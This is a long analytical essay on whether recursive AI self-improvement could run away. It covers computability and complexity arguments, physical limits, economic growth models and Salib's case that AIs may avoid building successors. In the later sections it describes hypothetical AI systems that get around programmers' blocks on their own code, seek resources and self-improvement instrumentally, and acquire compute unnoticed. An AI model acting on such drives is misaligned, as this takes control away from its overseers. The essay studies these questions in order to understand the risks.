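Yampolskiy lists this among the arguments against recursive self-improvement. The theorem is correct, but description length is a poor measure of ability, partly because it ignores running time. For example, one version of AlphaZero could practise for a single game and another for 10²⁰ games. If both get their random numbers from the same formula, their descriptions differ only in the number of games, which takes at most 67 bits to write, yet the first would be hopeless at Go and the second extremely strong.

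A shorter program can even be more capable than a longer one. One program might predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by drawing straight lines between a hundred recorded positions. A shorter, more accurate program needs only the ball's starting position and velocity, the strength of the Moon's gravity and a formula.

The theorem does rule out learning new facts without any information about them. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, a machine can't find out how it landed by improving itself; it has to look. A system sealed off from new information would eventually have only the consequences of what it already knew to work out, though that could take a very long time. The theorem sets no fixed limit for a system that takes in new information every day through cameras, laboratory instruments or an internet connection.

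Yampolskiy also reports a bound by Matt Mahoney, who considered a chain of programs in which each one prints the next and eventually does better than its predecessor at a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the description length of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because the first program and n are enough to specify the nth. A million takes 20 bits to write, so a million generations add about 20 bits to the description.

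Yampolskiy concludes from this that such a system could gain very little knowledge, which is true only if knowledge excludes whatever follows from the starting program. By that standard, a mathematician who proves a thousand theorems from a few axioms would have learned almost nothing, since a short program could list them all. The programs in Mahoney's chain also take in no data about the world, unlike any trained AI system.

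Yampolskiy also argues by contradiction that a program can't rewrite itself to solve a problem it couldn't solve before. If it did, the rewriting would be part of a way to solve the problem, so the program could solve it all along. But this holds only if "could" includes abilities the program gains later, and in that sense a child who will learn calculus in ten years can already do calculus.

He also argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. This is an obstacle to simulating the whole system exactly while it runs, but improving a system rarely requires such a simulation. Programmers speed up large programs by studying one part at a time. A system can also contain a complete description of itself, as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine did.

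Rice's theorem limits checking programs rather than building them. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as ever printing the word "stop". A system that searched through arbitrary programs for intelligent ones would run into this problem, but Yampolskiy accepts that the theorem is not an obstacle for programs designed with a specific goal in mind. A checker is still possible if it may answer "don't know", though a cautious system using one might reject a better successor because it couldn't get a definite answer.

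### Are intelligent tasks too hard to compute?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this quickly. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution this quickly. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as anything in NP. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. If they are right, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem this quickly.

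Some critics of the intelligence explosion, including Ramez Naam, argue from this kind of difficulty. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes such as NP-hard.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
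4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If the argument were sound, even very intelligent machines would have little effect on the world. Branwen accepts that it is valid but thinks every premise is questionable or false.

Claims that these tasks are hard usually refer to finding exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet people have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A route that is 0.05% too long would be good enough for a delivery company. Average cases can also be much easier than the worst ones. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take around n² steps on an unlucky list of n items but is usually faster than methods with a better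 worst-case guarantee.

An agent can often change the problem too. Warehouse robots may be worse than people at finding their way around, so engineers put barcodes on the floor. Ashby made the related point that finding one item among a million can take a million tests if each test checks one item, but only 20 if each test rules out half of the remaining items. Finding such tests is one of the main uses of intelligence.

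How much more computing power helps depends on how fast a problem's difficulty grows with its size. With a million times more power, an agent can solve problems 1,000 times larger if the number of steps grows as n², and 100 times larger if it grows as n³. If the number of steps doubles with each added item, the agent can handle only 20 more items. The critics are right that more power makes only a slight difference in that last case, and anything that requires an exact solution to such a problem will stay out of reach at large sizes. In the other cases, faster hardware and better code help a great deal. An agent may also be able to acquire more hardware, and Branwen notes that calculations based on a fixed amount of computing power leave this out.

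Small advantages can bring large rewards when agents compete. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of 2882 with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. By these ratings, Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages also accumulate over time, as an extra 1% annual return does for an investor. Even machines that were no better than people at any task would have the advantage of being easy to copy. Training a human Go champion takes more than fifteen years, while making a second AlphaZero takes only as long as copying a file.

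These replies refute the general argument, though they don't show that any particular task is easy. A proof that a problem is hard for everyone also gives people no advantage over machines. The entrepreneur Nathan Myhrvold once argued that mathematicians never need to worry about running out of work, because some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers. Branwen answers that Go is computationally hard in the same sense, and machines already play it far better than people.

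### Physical limits on computing

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A computer the width of the Earth would need at least 42 thousandths of a second to send a message across itself. At today's chip speeds, each part could do more than a hundred million steps in that time. So a very large mind couldn't think both quickly and as a single unit. To think quickly, it would have to work more like an organisation, with parts that do most of their thinking separately.

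The human brain is far below this limit. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and cross a brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide, with signals moving at the speed of light, could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can.

Energy is the other constraint. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, although estimates vary enormously. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, an ideal computer could perform about 7,000 times as many operations a second as the brain on the same power. With a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station,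 it could perform several hundred billion times as many. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do even more with the same power.

Quantum mechanics and relativity also limit how fast matter can process information. This maximum, called Bremermann's limit, is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, roughly 10³⁵ times the estimate for the brain. No known engineering comes close to it.

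These numbers measure computing, not intelligence, and nobody knows how much ability a thousand times more computing would add. But they show that physical limits on speed and energy won't stop machines near human level. Machines would run into shortages of chips, electricity or money long before they reached those limits.

### Chaos and prediction

In forecasting, by contrast, the limit can be close to what people already do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind that is bound by the laws of physics but can have any amount of intelligence and computing power. They say it could have little advantage over people at a task that is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well.

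Chaotic systems often make prediction hard in this second way, because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its original size. The forecast will then last ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add another ten days, and instruments a million times more precise would add twenty. Eventually Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a particle's position and momentum together, prevents any further improvement.

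Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, after which historical averages for the same place are more accurate. A superintelligence could probably forecast somewhat further ahead, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year.

A superintelligence could still predict much about chaotic systems. In simple ones, the statistics are predictable even when individual events are not, which is why people can say that July will be warmer than January. In others, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but that it's still unclear how much this affects the brain as a whole. If it makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate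 people precisely over long periods. I would not count on this for much protection, because a superintelligence could do what swindlers do, which is watch how their victims react and adjust what they say.

Feedback of this kind can often replace prediction. Branwen cites a remark attributed to von Neumann, from a lecture on the weather around 1950, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will tip a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by making small corrections. Chaos therefore limits plans that an agent must fix far in advance much more than plans it can revise. A system that trains its own successor may not foresee how the training will turn out, but it can stop partway, test the result and change course.

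## Models of how difficulty grows with intelligence

No known theorem or law of physics determines how much harder each improvement in intelligence is than the one before. People who model self-improvement therefore assume an answer and calculate what follows. Depending on the assumption, progress stops after a few generations, continues at a steady pace, or accelerates.

### Naam's model

Ramez Naam thinks that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. He draws an analogy with computational chemistry, where even the fastest and least accurate methods need a number of steps that grows with the square of the problem's size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes two of his posts, one of which includes a calculation by a reader, Paul Baumbart. In this calculation, "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research, and a mind of level 1 can build a mind of level 2.

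Suppose that the difficulty of building a mind rises as the kth power of its level. A mind of level I can do I times as much design work as a mind of level 1, so it can build something I times as difficult as a mind of level 2:

(next level)ᵏ = I × 2ᵏ

next level = 2 × I^(1/k)

| k | First four successors | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| 1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3.17, 4.32, 5.30 | 8 |
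| 2 | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam also considers exponential difficulty. If each extra level multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, the levels run 2, 2.69, 2.99 and approach 3.15.

He concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. In this model, that is true whenever k is above 1, but the limit can still be very high. With k = 1.1, ability levels off at 2,048 times its starting value. If k is below 1, perhaps because better theories make design easier, ability rises faster and faster. With k = 0.5, successive levels are 2, 8 and 128. Nobody has measured k for minds, and the exponent for simulating molecules is poor evidence of its value.

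### Where the 70% figure comes from

Naam also wrote that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. But with k = 2, the formula above implies that a mind of level 2 can build one of level 2.83, which is 141% as intelligent as itself.

The difference comes from what a mind of level 1 can build. To get 70%, Naam has to assume that it can build only another mind of level 1. The formula then loses its factor of 2, so a mind of level 2 can build one of level √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But this assumption contradicts his own scenario, in which a human team at level 1 built a mind of level 2.

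If he defended the figure by saying that the team was lucky, or worked for decades while the AI gets only a few years, the figure would depend on luck or time, and the AI could work for decades too. Branwen adds that the AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100% as intelligent with very little effort.

### More computing power, more copies and work already done

The limit of 4 for k = 2 also assumes that each generation does its design work with a fixed amount of computing power. Naam acknowledges that Baumbart's curves leave out general improvements in hardware. Suppose that C copies of the AI work together and that their efforts simply add up:

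next level = 2 × √(I × C)

The limit is now 4C, so a hundred copies could reach level 400. If the number of copies doubles with every generation, the levels run 2, 4, 8, 16 again, despite the squared difficulty.

In practice, many copies working together may produce less than the sum of what each could produce alone, because they may duplicate each other's work and some problems need a more capable mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If quantity could always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

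The model also assumes that every generation starts from scratch. Suppose instead that each mind keeps its maker's work and only has to do the extra work needed to reach the next level. With k = 2, going from level 1 to level 2 raises the difficulty from 1 to 4, so a mind of level 1 does three units of work per generation. A mind of level 2 does six, which brings the total to 10 and the next level to √10, or 3.16. The following levels are 4.41, 5.72 and 7.06. The levels keep rising without limit, and the steps between them slowly approach 1.5 levels per generation.

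So squared difficulty produces Naam's ceiling only if the budget is fixed and each attempt starts over. AI companies only partly start over, since they often train large models from scratch but keep their code, data and methods.

### Chalmers and Yudkowsky on returns

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence. In Naam's model, this is true only if k is 1 or less. If k is 2, the first successor is 100% better than its maker, and the next three are 41%, 19%, and 9% better than theirs. Naam therefore rejects one of Chalmers's premises, not his reasoning from them.

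Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person can't settle who is right, because it covers only one part of the scale. A better designer can build a better machine even if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence. Estimating k requires knowing whether the better designer's advantage keeps growing in proportion at higher levels of intelligence.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more or better thinking an AI can do after using its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power. If each unit of improvement makes possible another half a unit, one initial unit leads to two units in total. If each makes possible 0.9 units, the total is ten. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit.

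His main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, even though a large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous. Natural selection would hardly have kept favouring larger brains if the extra capacity had brought little benefit. Evolution itself didn't become more intelligent during this time, whereas an AI would use its own growing ability to search for further improvements.

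This is decent evidence that better brains continued to bring benefits up to human level. It is weaker evidence about k, because it mostly concerns how useful a better brain is to its owner, not how hard the next one is to design.

### Benthall on prediction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a similar idea into an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

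Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replies that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence too, perhaps because the system makes the easy improvements first. If optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and intelligence grows only linearly, as it did above when each mind kept its maker's work.

To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which is part of almost every intelligent task. He considers an agent that starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them as evidence arrives. It could improve in four ways:

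- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It could calculate them faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better initial beliefs, but by definition these are whatever it believed before seeing any data, so it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that an agent can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, and that faster hardware and better data matter more. He admits that this isn't a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

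Benthall's argument works best for a sealed system, which could never learn how a hidden coin had landed, and is much less convincing for AI systems in general. No system can do better than a perfect update, but exact updating is far too slow for most real problems, so there may be a lot of room for better approximations. His point about initial beliefs is true mainly because of how he defines them. AI researchers have found network designs that learn much more from the same data, and an AI could look for others by testing them. Benthall would count the results of those tests as data, but the tests need only a computer. Data is therefore easy to get for research on AI itself, and much harder to get for medicine or physics.

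### Returns to research

Economists have long studied how research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, and several researchers have applied their models to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research effort, λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one.

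Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of computers is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

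Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Swapping the two numbers gives an r of about 0.7, so each doubling takes 31% longer than the last. The first four take 4.5, 5.9, 7.7 and 10.1 months, and all nine take more than twelve years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months, and nine take a little over three years.

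Returns below 1 therefore make progress slower and slower, but they don't impose a ceiling. In Naam's model, difficulty grows with the square of intelligence. For one mind that keeps all its earlier work, this corresponds to returns of 0.5, so improvement never stops.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas get harder to find. His evidence includes a study of computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took around 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s.

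The same numbers also show that ideas got harder to find far too slowly to prevent acceleration if better chips had done the researchers' work. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times in that period. This gives returns of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. The figure for researchers alone would be lower because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the economists measured research by spending, which includes equipment as well as people.

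Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. This limit holds only while the remaining share stays at 10%. An AI that keeps improving might learn to do part of the remaining work, so the overall speedup depends on how fast that share shrinks.

Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. For chess, this depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's strength. Every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Neither scale is more correct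 than the other. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's objection better, because people care directly about how many days ahead a forecast is useful.

Finally, Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs rapid growth to continue for a long time, an unusual claim that requires strong evidence. In the example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster only if r stays at about 1.4 while software improves several hundredfold. A defender can reply that growth doesn't have to last forever to matter, since even a few fast doublings could take a system well past human level. But Thorstad is right that past returns are weak evidence about returns after software has improved that much.

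### The newest estimates

Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, divides progress into two parts. Efficiency is how much research AI systems do per unit of computing power on tasks they can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, as Thorstad expects. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

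Tadepalli estimates returns for efficiency from two growth rates. The work AI systems do per unit of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second (0.92/0.86) gives returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Tadepalli estimates that each time this horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that previously needed people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

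All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. It is also hard to measure, and estimates of its growth run from 9% a year to more than 200%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

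Tadepalli compares this result with earlier ones by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Ege Erdil and colleagues. Their ranges don't all have the same statistical meaning.

| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
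| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

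How far the returns are above 1 also matters. Suppose r = 1.07, with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Progress would speed up, but it would take about seven years to become ten times faster. By then the software would have improved by a factor of more than a hundred trillion, if that is possible. In practice, returns of 1.07 would look much more like returns of 0.95 than 1.4.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

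AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves this out. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example through better choices about which ones to run. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. At σ = 0, a company that has just enough computers for its 100 researchers gains nothing by hiring 900 more.

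Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during this time. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and employees are good substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58.

But the largest models also grew enormously, so experiments near full scale required more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second specification, which counts how many near-frontier experiments a company has enough compute to run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

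If the first specification is right, an explosion from better software alone is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If the second is right, an explosion could happen only if improvements made further improvements easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers could already have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which of the two specifications is right. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second specification, this is nearly the same as assuming that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. That specification addresses the sceptics' worry more directly, but the evidence for it is worse. Chan and colleagues add that researchers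 can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. If AI systems get better at this, the bottleneck could become less severe.

### Infinite growth, ceilings and the length of each round

Some of these equations lead to infinity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, consider a capability I that grows at a rate of at least a × Iᵖ. If p is above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of

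I₀^(1−p) / (a × (p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting capability. With I₀ = 1, a = 0.1 per year and p = 1.5, this is 20 years. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, it never happens.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He argues that even the mathematical result depends on treating progress as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in rounds. In an example from Ray Solomonoff, AIs doing research double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. But if no round can be shorter than three months, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so growth could still be extremely fast but not infinite.

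In the example with r = 1.4, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can currently take three months or more. To keep up the pace, developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or make training much faster.

Ord also describes how a ceiling could appear. The economists' equation can't produce one, because in it returns shrink in the same way at every scale. A ceiling needs an extra term that starts small and grows faster than the rest, as in

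dA/dt = 0.1A − 0.0001A²

This model expresses the argument for a limit mathematically. Growth is almost 10% a year at A = 1, falls to 5% at A = 500, and stops at A = 1,000. Ord mentions one possible cause, a system "straining under the growing size or complexity", which could stop improvement long before the system was as good as it could be.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from records of computing power, energy use and test scores to find out whether growth could run away. Ord replies that returns over a finite period can't show whether a process will explode, because that depends on what happens later. Ceilings are just as hard to predict. In the equation above, growth at A = 10 is 9.9% a year, and nobody could tell from noisy data that it would stop.

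### Luuk's simulation

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to study how much intelligence speeds up discovery. An agent faces 100 real hypotheses and, in most scenarios, several hundred useless ones, which it tests one at a time. If a hypothesis is useful, the agent adds it to its knowledge, which can make further hypotheses available for testing. A run ends when the agent has no real hypotheses left that it can test.

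Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the economists' β). With probability β, the agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction f of the available hypotheses are useful, the chance that it picks a useful one is β + (1 − β)f. The advantage of a more intelligent agent is therefore

speed-up = (β_high + (1 − β_high)f) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)f)

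Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one. If half of the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast as the regular one, because guessing also works well. If one in a hundred is useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses are, the speed-up can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

He ran each scenario 100 times. A test takes one unit of time in the digital domain and 100 in the physical domain. In some scenarios, ten important hypotheses also need authorisation, which makes them 20 times slower to test in the digital domain and five times slower in the physical one.

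| Scenario | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence gives about the same relative advantage in both domains, but the superintelligent agent still needs about 93 times as long in the physical domain as in the other. Authorisation slows the superintelligent agent by a larger factor than the regular agent, because the superintelligent agent wastes so little time on useless tests.

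The bound of 9 follows almost entirely from how Luuk defines intelligence. β is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. An agent that starts at 0.1 can therefore never become more than ten times better. If he had set the regular agent at 0.001, the maximum would have been 1,000. The simulation doesn't show where human scientists belong on this scale.

The definition also leaves out much of what intelligence is good for. In the simulation, a more intelligent agent can't invent a faster test, run several tests at once, design one that settles many hypotheses, or use theory to avoid testing. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his model doesn't include this, but he argues that developing and checking them would also take time. That is true, but an instrument only has to be developed and checked once, and it can then speed up thousands of experiments.

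Luuk sees the hypotheses that open up new ones as a small-scale version of recursive self-improvement. But β, which sets how well the agent chooses what to test, stays the same throughout each run, so the agent learns more without getting better at choosing. The simulation supports his claim that slow experiments delay even a very intelligent agent. It can't show whether an agent that became more intelligent would find each further improvement too hard.

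## Whether a capable system would choose to keep expanding

Growth models usually assume that a system that can improve itself will do so, but a system may have the ability without having a reason to use it. Here, an AI system "wants" something if it acts as if that were its goal, whether or not it feels anything.

### Why almost any goal favours more ability

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Intelligence is not a goal in itself for the robot, but making its algorithms more efficient will improve its play in every later game. Omohundro concludes that the robot would be "strongly motivated" to improve itself and would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. For instance, if its programmers blocked its access to its own code, it might build a second system to do the calculations it couldn't do itself. The same reasoning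 applies to most other goals.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and greater intelligence, help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to fill out tax returns, for example, but no drive to do so. In a more recent version of the argument, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

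Bostrom's argument applies only if the agent's goal extends into the future, more intelligence would help achieve it, and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The reason to expand is strongest for an agent whose goals are nearly unbounded and which could become the first superintelligence, because it might then shape the future without rivals. The goal of winning as many chess games as possible is nearly unbounded, unlike the goal of winning one game next Tuesday.

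Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to become more rational, because others can exploit an irrational agent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying for flights and never be satisfied. Bostrom answers that such flaws do little harm to an agent that rarely meets anyone who would exploit them. Real agents may therefore be less single-minded than the theory suggests. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) examines four possible weaknesses in the framework, including "the messy case of human motivations".

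### Reasons to stop

A system might keep expanding even after it has met a goal that seems to need no further intelligence, such as making 32 paperclips. Bostrom points out that it could never be quite certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to recheck. It would stop only if checking had some drawback for it or it had something better to do. Designers could perhaps make it stop sooner by giving it a goal that also favors using less time and energy.

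Greater intelligence also has drawbacks, such as the effort needed to acquire it and the memory it uses. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example from nature. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

A larger system is also harder to coordinate. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) points out that corporations and governments often act against the goals of the people in them. A group of AI copies could have the same problem, and it would probably get worse as the group grew. Bostrom writes that even an agent with no rivals might avoid technologies that could threaten its internal stability. Such an agent might stop growing well before its complexity ceiling.

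Finally, a successor might not share its maker's goals. Omohundro also warned that if the chess robot accidentally changed its goals, it might behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything.

How much of this risk is worth taking depends on how much the system stands to gain. Let p be the chance that the present system achieves its goal, p′ the chance that a successor with the same goal would achieve it, and q the chance that the successor ends up with a different goal. If a different goal means certain failure by the maker's standards, building the successor is worthwhile when

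(1 − q) × p′ > p

If p is 50% and p′ is 90%, the system should accept any q below 44%. If p is already 99% and p′ is 99.9%, it should accept only a q below 0.9%. So a system that can already achieve its goal almost perfectly has a strong reason not to expand.

A system with an unbounded goal, by contrast, may keep expanding even when it risks losing that goal. Suppose the goal is to make paperclips, and each generation doubles the number the system can make but has a 10% chance of no longer pursuing that goal. The expected number of paperclips still rises by 80% per generation, so a system that maximises this number would continue, even though the goal has only a 12% chance of surviving twenty generations.

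### Salib's argument

Salib thinks this last risk would keep most AI systems that could improve themselves from doing so, at least for a while. People fear advanced AI because it might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and be too capable to stop. A more capable successor would pose the same threat to the AI that built it.

Salib argues that an AI might fail to give its successor the same goal, because training often produces a goal that only resembles the one it rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

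The same thing could happen between an AI and its successor. Suppose that people reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, though from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent. The first AI can't copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that it can't interpret. It would run the same risk if it retrained itself. Exact copies would have the same goal, but if that goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", they would compete with the original.

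Salib then considers three abilities: improving oneself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor (making sure it shares its maker's goals). These could appear in any order, but Salib thinks the most likely is recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment. Most people can understand why a smarter machine might be dangerous, few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. In that order, an AI would already know that improving itself was unsafe when it learned how to do it. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

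If alignment were solved before self-improvement, there would be no such pause. But that would mean alignment is the easier problem, so people would probably solve it soon too.

The economist Joshua Gans had already used formal models to ask whether an AI would have an incentive to improve itself. He assumed that the AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve alignment. Salib's argument doesn't depend on either assumption.

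In Salib's scenario, the system could build a successor that it couldn't control, so it chooses to stop before doing so.

### Replies to Salib

A system could make many improvements with little risk of changing its goals, such as moving to faster computers, adding memory or training narrow programs to help it. Salib agrees that better hardware is less risky, but says that the gains would be limited, that people might notice the system building a chip factory, and that thinking much faster could itself change its priorities. The need for a factory is a weak obstacle, since anyone with money can rent computers. Improvements like these might take a system well past human level before it had to risk changing its goals.

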